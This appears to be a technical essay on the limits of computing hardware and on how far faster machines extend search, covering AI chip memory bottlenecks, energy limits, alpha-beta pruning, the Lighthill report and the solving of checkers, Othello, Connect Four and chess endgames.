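A general-purpose processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it, collect the numbers, do the arithmetic and store the result. The arithmetic uses only a small part of the energy. A circuit designed for one job can pass each result straight to the unit that uses it next, and designers can use the space saved for more units. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue used such circuits, as did machines built to search for secret keys. But such a chip is expensive to design and may be useless for anything else.

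AI chips are specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. They also save circuitry by using shorter numbers. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers involves 1,024 pairs of digits and multiplying two 4-bit ones involves 16. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between chips. Specialisation and shorter numbers together let the GB300 do nearly 190 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones.

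New number formats spread slowly because programmers have to learn how to use them without making the results too inaccurate. In the past, they took three or four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Most exact searches cannot use them at all, because these searches cannot tolerate errors. In a checkers program, for example, one wrong bit would change the position being examined.

### Waiting for memory

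Arithmetic has sped up far more than memory. The 7090's memory delivered one 36-bit word about every two microseconds, or about 40 bytes for each floating-point operation it could perform. For a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a peak of 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations and 5.76 × 10^14 bytes of memory traffic per second. That is 1,250 operations per byte, and a program that does fewer leaves some arithmetic units idle.

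Language models often do far fewer operations per byte than the rack can. They write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the chip performs one multiplication and one addition with every weight (stored number) that the model uses. A four-bit weight occupies half a byte, so this comes to four operations per byte, or 0.3% of what the rack could do. Serving many users together raises this share, because the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. By this estimate, a little over 300 users would keep the arithmetic units busy.

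Epoch AI did a fuller calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Reading a request of 8,000 tokens takes the rack about one millisecond of computation per user, because it can process all the tokens in parallel. It has to generate a reply of 1,000 tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The rack reads 500 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the work. Each user then adds about half a millisecond for reading the data stored for that user's text, which can't be shared with other users.

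Search programs differ in how much data they must fetch for each calculation. A program that tests secret keys can produce the next candidate by counting, so it fetches almost nothing and runs at full speed. A program that looks up each position in a huge table fetches a few dozen bytes from an unpredictable place and then makes one or two comparisons. Its speed depends on latency, the delay before the first byte arrives. GPU memory bandwidth has risen two- or threefold with each generation, but latency "has not improved at all", according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. A chip can hide the delay by working on many lookups at once, but only if they are independent. Spreading the table over several machines adds network delay.

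Some designers put the memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits. Groq's chip moves data at 150 terabytes a second, about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many such chips. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, announced that they would combine their hardware. Nvidia's GB300s will process the requests and Cerebras machines will generate the replies, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). The companies gave no benchmark results.

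### Capacity for running AI agents

Memory matters more for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, because each step adds to the text the model must take into account. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to measure chips for this kind of work. Inference means running a trained model. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second, and expresses the result as an equivalent number of GB300s.

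The size of a hardware improvement depends heavily on how it is measured. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports from the index that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of Nvidia's older H100 on agent work, but only 2.5 times its speed on 8-bit arithmetic.

Memory explains a good deal of this. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 of them. By Epoch AI's figures, a user with 128,000 tokens of text needs about 4.5 more, so there is room for about 31 users, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, enough for about 62 users per chip. Group size also matters, since the same chips have about 1.9 times as much capacity in racks of 72 as in groups of eight.

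Epoch AI applied the index to its records of chip sales and calculated that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 18, 2026). At these rates, capacity for agents doubles every five and a half months and 8-bit capacity every nine. Both rates include growth in the number of chips sold. Their ratio suggests that the average unit of computing capacity became almost 1.8 times as useful for agents.

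Any single number for inference performance depends on how quickly each user must get an answer. Nexithon Technologies cites test results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second in total but only 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to about 800. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that, at the most favourable setting, GB300 racks beat H100s by 65 times at 8 bits, well above the index's 25.

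### Energy limits

Heat already limits how fast a chip can run, so future speed depends largely on how much energy each operation takes. Koomey and colleagues compared computers from 1946 to 2009 and found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years. The trend held through vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Koomey later found that it had slowed after 2000 to a doubling about every 2.6 years, as expected from the end of Dennard scaling.

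Physics sets a minimum energy use for computers that discard information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, so at its peak speed each four-bit operation takes about 9 × 10^-14 joules, or 30 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The true gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a useful one.

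Present chip technology will probably stop becoming more efficient long before it reaches Landauer's limit. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers that switch by moving electrons could become 10^11 times as efficient. By 2009 their efficiency had risen by a factor of 4 × 10^4, according to Koomey and colleagues, which left a further factor of 2.5 million. That is 21 more doublings, which would take 33 years at the old rate or 55 at the slower one.

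A later estimate leaves much less room for improvement. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy that chips lose in switching, in their wires and through leakage. CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all of today's chips. Their central estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. It is about 400 times the efficiency of the GB300, based on that chip's rated speed and power. Reaching the ceiling would take eight or nine doublings, or a little over 20 years at the slower rate. This estimate deserves more weight than Feynman's because it includes the energy lost in the wires, which better switches cannot eliminate.

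### How much growth is left

One argument that growth is running out is that several of its sources can be used only once. Clock speeds have barely moved in 20 years. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number is a single bit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialisation is also limited, because once a chip does only one job, improving it much further requires better transistors or a better method.

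In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson and colleagues argued that decades of ever-faster chips had let programmers write wasteful software, so better programs, better algorithms and chips designed to suit them could still bring large gains. As an example, they multiplied two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. A simple program in Python, a popular but slow language, took about seven hours. The same method in C, a language closer to the machine, took nine minutes. They then used all 18 cores, rearranged the work so that data stayed in fast memory, and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. The program then took 0.41 seconds, which made it more than 60,000 times as fast as the Python version on the same computer. They warned that such gains would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the steady gains from smaller transistors.

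Software has since made inference faster too. Nvidia reported that new software alone made its GB300 racks 2.7 times as fast on one large model in six months, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. In a separate method, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass over its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The method works because the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory.

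New hardware is also becoming more specialised. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents need a mixture of chips because the ratio of arithmetic to memory varies so much between tasks. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 rack. This is Nvidia's own measurement, and again a best case.

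These results are evidence against the claim that growth has stopped, at least for neural networks. They are weaker evidence that growth can continue for decades, because there is only so much waste to remove. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, it found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Perfect software could therefore make the arithmetic about 1.5 times as fast and the memory traffic about 3.3 times as fast. Further gains would have to come from better chips or from methods that need fewer operations and fetch less data.

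## How much further a faster computer can search

A trillionfold gain in computing per dollar does not let a search reach a trillion times as far. If every step offers b choices, a search d steps deep has b^d sequences to examine. A machine that can examine C of them reaches the depth at which b^d = C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

d = log C / log b

Search depth grows with the logarithm of the number of positions examined, so a machine G times as fast searches log G / log b steps deeper, where b is the number of choices at each step. This gain is the same however deep the slower machine could search. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average (Marsland, 1986, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*). With 35 moves per position, searching 10^12 positions reaches a depth of 7.8 plies, or nearly four moves by each side. Doubling that depth takes 10^24 positions.

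C counts positions, and a computer needs many operations for each one. Samuel's program needed about sixty operations to try a move. Dividing C by 60 reduces the depth of a chess search by only a little over one ply.

A trillionfold gain in speed adds the following to various searches:

| Search | Work | What a trillionfold gain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every secret key of n bits | 2^n | 40 bits |
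| Checkers, every move (b = 3) | 3^d | 25 plies |
| Chess, every move (b = 35) | 35^d | 7.8 plies |
| Chess with ideal alpha-beta pruning | about 35^(d/2) | 15.5 plies |
| Go, every move (b = 250) | 250^d | 5 plies |
| Trying every order of n items | n! | from 10 items to 20 |
| Solving n equations in n unknowns | n^3 | 10,000 times as many equations |

The method taught in schools for solving a set of linear equations takes work proportional to the cube of the number of equations, so a faster machine multiplies the number it can solve in a given time. For problems where the work grows exponentially with size, a faster machine only adds to the size it can handle.

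*The Game of Chess* has an example of how little further a faster computer may be able to search. Its estimate of 100 possibilities for each pair of a move and a reply gives 10^60 variations for 30 pairs. At one variation a second, a computer would need about 3 × 10^52 years to search them all. A million machines that each took a nanosecond per variation would be 10^15 times as fast and would still need 3 × 10^37 years. Because each pair multiplies the number of variations by 100, the extra speed covers only seven and a half of the 30 pairs.

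### Alpha-beta pruning on a small tree

Lowering b helps much more than raising C, because it cuts the work at every step of the search. Alpha-beta pruning lowers b. The lecture notes *Alpha-Beta Pruning* illustrate it with a tree small enough to work through by hand, in which White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the scores are from White's point of view.

1. The replies to White's first move lead to scores of 3, 12 and 8. Black would choose 3, so White can be sure of at least 3.
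2. The first reply to White's second move leads to 2. Black can therefore hold this move to 2 or less, and White already has a better one. The program skips the other two replies.
3. The first reply to White's third move leads to 1, so the program skips the other two replies here as well.

White plays the first move and expects a score of 3. The program has examined five of the nine final positions, and no scores in the other four could have changed the result.

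In longer searches, the program carries two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program can drop a position once it finds that the position is worth no more than alpha or no less than beta, because one of the players will avoid it.

The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. Marsland gives a three-ply example with two choices at each ply, where the eight final scores from left to right are 5, 4, 6, 1, 9, 7, 3 and 2. White moves first and last.

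After White's first move and Black's first reply, White can choose between 5 and 4 and takes 5. Black's other reply lets White have 6, so Black will avoid it and the program skips the position worth 1. White's first move is therefore worth 5. After White's second move, one reply gives White 9 and the other gives 3, so Black chooses 3. The first move is better for White, and the program has examined seven of the eight positions to find it. If the program had examined Black's replies to the second move in the opposite order, it would have found the 3 first and, because 3 is less than 5, skipped the 9 and the 7. It would then have examined only five positions.

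### Why the best case is a square root

To show that a position is worth exactly 5 to White, a program has to prove that White can get at least 5 and that Black can prevent anything higher. The first proof needs only one good move at each of White's turns but must cover every reply by Black. Half the plies therefore have one branch and the other half have b, which gives about b^(d/2) final positions. The second proof has the same structure with the roles reversed, so it also covers about b^(d/2).

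The two proofs share only one line of play, the one in which both sides make their best moves. For an even number of plies the total is therefore 2b^(d/2) − 1, about twice the square root of b^d. *Alpha Beta Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1963) credits this result to Michael Levin and illustrates it with a tree of three moves per position and four plies, where the search needs only 17 of the 81 final positions. The gap widens quickly with depth. For 40 moves per position and eight plies, the Chessprogramming wiki gives 6.55 trillion final positions for a full search and 5.12 million for the best case.

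A program that always examined the worst moves first would save no work. Lecture notes by Sturtevant (2013) give the work for an average ordering as b^(3d/4), and at that rate a trillionfold gain in speed would add about 10 plies of chess.

Good chess programs first try captures, which often refute a bad move, and moves that have just refuted another move. They also search to one ply, then two, then three, starting each search with the best moves from the last. Repeating the shallower searches adds little time because each search is much larger than the one before.

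Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions where pruning was possible and the program had searched deeply, the first move it tried was good enough to allow pruning more than 90% of the time. They also cite earlier measurements in which four chess programs examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions. A factor of 2.2 reduces the search depth by less than half a ply. However, they warn that programs look more efficient than they are when they search to an odd number of plies. Most of the positions that the last ply adds to such a search follow from positions where the program has to examine every move anyway, so poor move ordering adds no work there.

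Programs can go below this minimum by storing results and reusing them when a position recurs. In the tests by Plaat and colleagues, this cut the best-case tree to a quarter of its size in a nine-ply chess search and to a ninth in a 15-ply checkers search. Each saving is equivalent to removing about 14% of the moves at every position, so it grows as the search gets deeper.

### How long to wait for one more step

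If computing per dollar doubles every T years and each extra step multiplies the work of a search by b, a fixed budget buys one more step every T × log₂ b years. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, that means one more bit of a secret key every 1.7 years and one more ply of full-width chess every 8.7 years.

But the 1.7-year figure includes gains from arithmetic on very short numbers, which exact searches can rarely use. Coyle and Hampton's slower rates for 2015 to 2022 are a better guide. They found doubling times of about 3.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic on graphics chips and about 6.1 years (12% a year) for ordinary processors running many whole-number tasks at once.

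| Gain | Years at a 1.7-year doubling | Years at 3.7 | Years at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key bit | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| One ply of checkers, every move | 2.7 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| One ply of chess, ideal pruning | 4.4 | 9.5 | 16 |
| One ply of chess, every move | 8.7 | 19 | 31 |
| Twice as many equations | 5.1 | 11 | 18 |

Since chess programs run badly on graphics chips, the last column is the most realistic for them. Even with ideal pruning, a chess programmer who relied on hardware alone would wait most of a career to search two plies deeper.

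### When it pays to start later

Someone with a very long calculation and money for only one computer may finish sooner by waiting to buy it, because later computers are faster. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when this is true in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*.

If a job would take N months on a machine bought today, and speed at a given price doubles every T months, then waiting s months to buy the machine makes the total time s + N × 2^(−s/T). Waiting shortens the computation at a rate of ln 2 / T, or about 3.9% a month when T is 18. Waiting another month reduces the total time as long as 3.9% of the computation time is more than a month, which means the computation would still take longer than T / ln 2, or about 26 months.

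So a job that would take less than 26 months finishes soonest if it is started immediately, and a longer one if it is started once new machines can do it in 26 months. For a job of 41.2 months, that means waiting a year. Including the wait, the job takes about 38 months, over three months less than if it had been started at once.

With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the threshold is about two and a half years:

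| Time on a machine bought now | Best wait | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 100 years | 9.1 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,000 years | 14.7 years | 17.2 years |
| 1 million years | 32 years | 34 years |

The calculation assumes that the buyer keeps one machine to the end. Someone who always rented the newest machine at that price and could carry over partial results would finish the 100-year job in about nine years by starting at once. Only 13% of the work would be done in the first half of that time, so the rent for those early years would buy very little computing.

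The more serious assumption is that growth continues. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) already gives the slowdown as a reason to stop replacing computers every two years. If computing per dollar improves by 12% a year, the threshold for waiting rises to almost nine years. At 3% a year, the average across Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks for processors after 2015, the threshold is 34 years.

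Samuel's checkers estimate shows how heavily the table depends on its assumptions. His IBM 704 would have needed about 5 × 10^27 centuries to try 10^40 moves. If computing speed doubled every 20 months from 1959 onwards, the search could finish in 2124 at the earliest, on a machine bought in 2121. That machine would have to be 2 × 10^29 times as fast as the 704 for the same money, whereas the first 65 years of growth produced a factor of about 10^12. Researchers solved checkers in 2007 by finding a way to examine far fewer positions.

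### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the "combinatorial explosion". As a program stores more knowledge, the number of ways to combine its facts and rules grows explosively. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion had been "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

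He accepted that programs could do well in narrow fields if their programmers put in enough human knowledge, and he cited one that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. He also accepted that computers could finish a mathematical proof by checking a limited number of remaining cases. He objected to general methods. He thought programs could recognise words spoken by many people only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits, and that machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach".

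Lighthill used chess as a test case. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced club players, and masters beat them easily. He argued that the computer contributed speed and that the intelligence was in the scoring rules people had written.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and used heuristics because of it. Heuristics are rules that direct a search towards promising places, often without a guarantee of finding the answer. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know. The AI pioneer John McCarthy made the same point about heuristics in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He also disagreed with Lighthill about chess, and wrote that programs usually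 went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, and rarely because they had misjudged a final position.

Lighthill was right about blind search in problems that can keep growing. If computing per dollar has doubled every 20 months, it has grown about two-billionfold since 1973. For a theorem prover with ten choices at each step and no guidance, that growth is enough to find proofs about nine steps longer. Someone choosing a secret key can cancel the gain by adding 31 bits, which adds almost no work for the key's owner.

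Lighthill's argument fails for a problem of fixed size within reach of faster computers. Finding a 56-bit key takes as many trials today as it did in the 1970s, so each doubling of speed halves the time needed, and eventually the search takes little time. Whether a fixed problem is within reach depends on how many doublings it needs, which the argument leaves out.

Searching chess exhaustively is far out of reach, but beating a chess master takes much less searching. The program only has to look far enough ahead to play better than its opponent, whose strength stays roughly the same from decade to decade. *The Game of Chess* reports that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon's machine Belle reached master level by examining 160,000 positions a second, with pruning that cut the work by a factor of more than 1,000. McCarthy was also wrong to expect that master-level play would need more than better tree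 search, in particular the ability to recognise patterns and break a position into smaller problems.

The argument also fails when a problem has structure that a method can exploit. Twenty names can be arranged in 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but a computer can alphabetise them with fewer than 100 comparisons, because a well-chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining orders. A huge number of combinations therefore means only that trying them one by one would be slow. Lighthill had good evidence that the general methods of 1972 had to search this way, but much weaker grounds for expecting that later methods would have to.

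### The energy cost of counting

When a search has no structure to exploit, physics limits how far an ordinary computer can go, however well it is engineered. To try every n-bit key, a machine must step through 2^n values, and an ordinary counter overwrites at least one bit at each step. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules (Landauer's limit), so counting through every value takes at least 2^n times that much energy, even if testing the keys takes none.

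The minimum energy needed to count through every 64-bit key is about a twentieth of a joule. For 128-bit keys it is 10^18 joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, roughly 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. At this minimum, the Sun's entire output for a year would be enough to count through every key of about 181 bits. Counting through every 256-bit key would take the Sun's output for 3 × 10^22 years, about two trillion times the age of the universe.

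Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer could count further. Running at 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of empty space, cuts the minimum energy a hundredfold, but that adds fewer than seven bits. Only a reversible computer could avoid the limit.

Real machines run out of energy much sooner. Nvidia's GB300 uses about 1.8 × 10^-11 joules per 32-bit operation at its rated speed and power. If testing a key takes 1,000 such operations, trying every 64-bit key would use about 90,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what eight or nine American homes use in a year. Trying every 128-bit key would use as much electricity as the world would generate in about 50 billion years at the current rate. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a ceiling for present chip technology that is about 400 times the GB300's efficiency. If 32-bit operations could improve by that much, the same energy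 would be enough to search keys fewer than nine bits longer.

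## Checkers solved and chess mastered

In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, but nobody knows the result of a perfectly played game of chess. Faster computers helped in both cases, though proving the result of a game requires much more searching than finding a strong move.

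### What counts as solving a game

People began calling checkers "solved" 45 years before it was. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion. According to the Chinook project's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win that title until 1966, and he won a six-game rematch by mail with one win and five draws. Writers nevertheless claimed, on the basis of the program's single win, that computers could not lose at checkers. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. In 1992 Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Alberta team, asked a member of Canada's research council why it had refused him money to study checkers. The member began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before.

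Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, used three definitions of a solved game from the computer scientist Victor Allis. To solve a game ultra-weakly is to prove the result of perfect play from the start, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution provides a strategy for every position, including those that arise only after bad mistakes. The weak and strong definitions both require that the strategy take a practical amount of computing, since otherwise minimax would already count as a solution to chess.

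### From a champion program to a proof

The Alberta team's original goal, in 1989, was to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Its program, Chinook, lost a match to him in 1992 by two wins to four, with 33 draws. It took the title in 1994, when Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six drawn games. By 1996 it was clearly stronger than any human player. It still lost very occasionally, usually because an opponent had reached a position early in the game that required looking more than 25 ply ahead, while Chinook normally looked about 19.

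Making a checkers program that could not lose, rather than one that almost never lost, meant dealing with the whole game. Checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, but many of them can't arise in a real game or would arise only in absurd ones, such as those with twelve kings on each side. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that just under 10^18 were worth considering. At a million positions a second, checking those would take about 32,000 years, though Schaeffer and Lake gave the figure as 100,000.

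Like alpha-beta pruning, a proof can skip most positions because it needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves. In the best case that leaves about the square root of the total, so Schaeffer and Lake calculated that a proof might need as few as 10^9 positions, though the hard part was identifying them.

### Working backwards from finished games

The team worked from both the start and the end of the game. For the end, it built endgame databases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with few pieces. The method, retrograde analysis, starts with one piece on the board, where the side that owns the piece has won, and then moves on to two pieces, three pieces and so on. Any capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result is already in the database.

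The program works out the other positions with two rules. A player can win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. A player loses if every move leads to a position that the opponent can win. The program applies these rules until they produce no new results. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them.

| Pieces on the board | Positions | Database finished |
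|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 7.4 × 10^6 | 1989 |
| Up to 8 | 4.4 × 10^11 | 1996 |
| Up to 10 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 2005 |
| Up to 24 (the whole game) | 5.0 × 10^20 | Never attempted |

When the eight-piece databases were ready, the team found that a proof was still out of reach and gave up. The Chinook project dates this break from 1997 to 2001. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) recounts that the team started again after noticing how much computers had improved. The eight-piece databases had taken seven years to compute, and in 2001 the same job took a month. That is 84 times as fast, but the speedup doesn't measure hardware improvement alone because the number of machines also changed. The project was using more than 200 processors at once at its peak in 1992.

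The finished ten-piece databases took up 237 gigabytes, with an average of 154 positions per byte. They cover less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions. But players must capture whenever they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and most games soon reach a position in the databases.

### Searching forwards from the opening

The forward search began full operation in 2004. A program called the proof-tree manager kept a tree of the moves examined so far. For each position, it kept a proof number, a lower bound on how many more positions the proof would have to settle. Suppose a player has three moves that need at least 3, 5 and 9 more positions. The proof number is 3 if one good move is enough, or 17 if the proof must cover all three. The manager always worked next where the least remained to be done.

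The manager sent the chosen positions to other computers, about 50 on average in the last year. Each computer first ran Chinook's alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds, looking 17 to 23 ply ahead. If that didn't settle the position, it ran a search based on proof numbers for another 100 seconds. Many positions still had no proven result, so the manager used Chinook's scores as guesses for them. At first it treated any fairly large advantage as a win, which gave it a rough outline of the proof. It then raised the threshold step by step and filled in the gaps, until only real wins counted.

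The proof rests on 19 openings of three ply each. Players number the squares from 1 to 32, and one of Black's first moves goes from square 9 to square 13. If White answers by moving from 22 to 17, Black has to capture, and the search showed that the resulting position is a draw. The search also showed that Black can at least draw against each of White's six other replies, so this first move leads to a draw. For each of Black's other first moves, the team only had to show that White had a reply that stopped Black from winning, which took far less work.

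The manager sent out about 15 million positions, of which only 3.3 million turned out to be necessary. The last branches finished on April 27, 2007, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, and the team announced the result two days later. The result is a weak solution, meaning that the program can't lose from the starting position, but the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders.

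Such a long computation could have contained an error. The team checked its results as it went, and other people independently verified parts of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that one wrong result 40 ply from the start would almost certainly not change the outcome, since it would have to affect the best choice at every ply on the way back. This argument works well for a random disk error but less well for a programming mistake that affects many positions in the same way, so the independent checks matter more.

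### Checkers on Samuel's imaginary machine

Schaeffer and colleagues roughly estimate that the forward search covered 10^14 positions. The stored tree has about 10^7 positions, and each required a search of about 10^7 more. Their other figures are consistent with this estimate. Fifteen million searches of up to 115 seconds each would take at most about 55 years of computer time, or 13 months on 50 computers.

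At 3 × 10^9 steps a second, Samuel's imaginary machine would need the following times:

| Task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's estimate of all lines of play | 10^40 | 10^21 centuries |
| Alpha-beta with ideal pruning and no databases | about 10^21 | about 10,000 years |
| Every position once | 5 × 10^20 | 5,300 years |
| Forward search in the actual proof | about 10^14 | 9 hours |
| Every position in the ten-piece databases once | 3.9 × 10^13 | under 4 hours |

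The alpha-beta figure comes from the Alberta team, who called its assumptions unreasonably optimistic. The figure in the last row is too low because retrograde analysis visits each position several times, but even ten visits per position would take only a day and a half.

If 50 computers did 10^14 steps in 13 months, together they examined about three million positions a second, a thousandth of the speed of Samuel's imaginary computer. The IBM 704 could try fewer than 700 moves a second, so the speed of the search had risen only a few thousandfold, while the number of steps had fallen by a factor of 10^26.

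That comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of the methods. Nineteen of the 26 orders of magnitude come from counting positions instead of paths, and no competent programmer would have followed every path. The other seven come from the proof itself. Better hardware was still essential, since the 704 would have needed more than 4,500 years for the forward search alone and could not have stored 237 gigabytes. Hardware also largely determined when the proof could be done, because the team published its plan of working from both ends in 1996 and then had to wait for computers that could carry it out.

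### Connect Four and Othello

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six cells and try to line up four. James Allen solved it in 1988, and Allis did so independently 15 days later. Both relied mainly on rules about who controls which cells, because the computers of the time were too slow for a plain search. The first player wins by starting in the centre.

Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10^12 positions, roughly a hundred-millionth as many as checkers. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the result for all of them in 47 hours on one core of a desktop processor with 128 gigabytes of memory. The program handled positions in large sets rather than one at a time, describing each set with a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions about the cells. The finished table takes 89.6 gigabytes. In 2014 another group had estimated 93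 days for a similar job on a machine with more memory. Without the table, Böck's fairly basic alpha-beta search proves the first player's win in 128 seconds.

Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw. The game starts with 60 empty squares and normally ends when the board is full. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 squares left, counting mirror images once, and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the score of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if right, would together prove a draw. Checking these estimates required exact results for 1.5 billion positions with 36 squares left, and all 2,587 estimates were right.

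Edax examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions, about 15,000 times as many as the forward search in checkers. At the speed Takizawa reports, this search takes around 1,300 core-years on 3-gigahertz processors, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Samuel's imaginary machine would have needed 16 years to examine as many positions.

Much of this work went into lopsided positions that Edax rated as clearly won or lost. A program can play well without searching these positions, but a proof has to cover them. Othello's solution is also only weak, so Takizawa's software may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. Takizawa proposed the name "semi-strong" for a solution that always exploits mistakes, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) presented one for Othello on a six-by-six board.

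### Chess endgame tables

Programmers have used retrograde analysis on chess since the 1970s. The resulting tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. A team using the Lomonosov supercomputer in Moscow finished a seven-piece set in 2012 and found a forced mate that takes 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that in 2018 a volunteer, Bojun Guo, made a more compact set in five months on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. That set takes up 18.4 terabytes.

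There are 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, so one more piece multiplies the work by about 90, or six and a half doublings. Marc Bourzutschky found a way to solve a useful part of the eight-piece set first. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables that he helped put online, which cover positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until someone makes a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position already in the tables. The calculation can therefore skip most of the other eight-piece endings it would normally need. The tables hold 5 × 10^14 positions in about 69 terabytes. They cover only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games.

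Storage is the main obstacle to a full eight-piece set. In 2022 ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* gave an expected size of more than 700 terabytes. In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who wrote the program behind the 2018 set, released a new program that can make eight-piece tables on a well-equipped PC. He estimated the full set at 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. He had made two of its 2,520 tables, one of which took less than six hours. The largest would take weeks each, and he did not expect anyone to finish the set before 2030.

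| Game | Positions | What researchers have computed | Positions examined or stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | Every position | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Proof of a draw | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Proof of a draw | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Chess with 7 pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | Every position | 4.2 × 10^14 |
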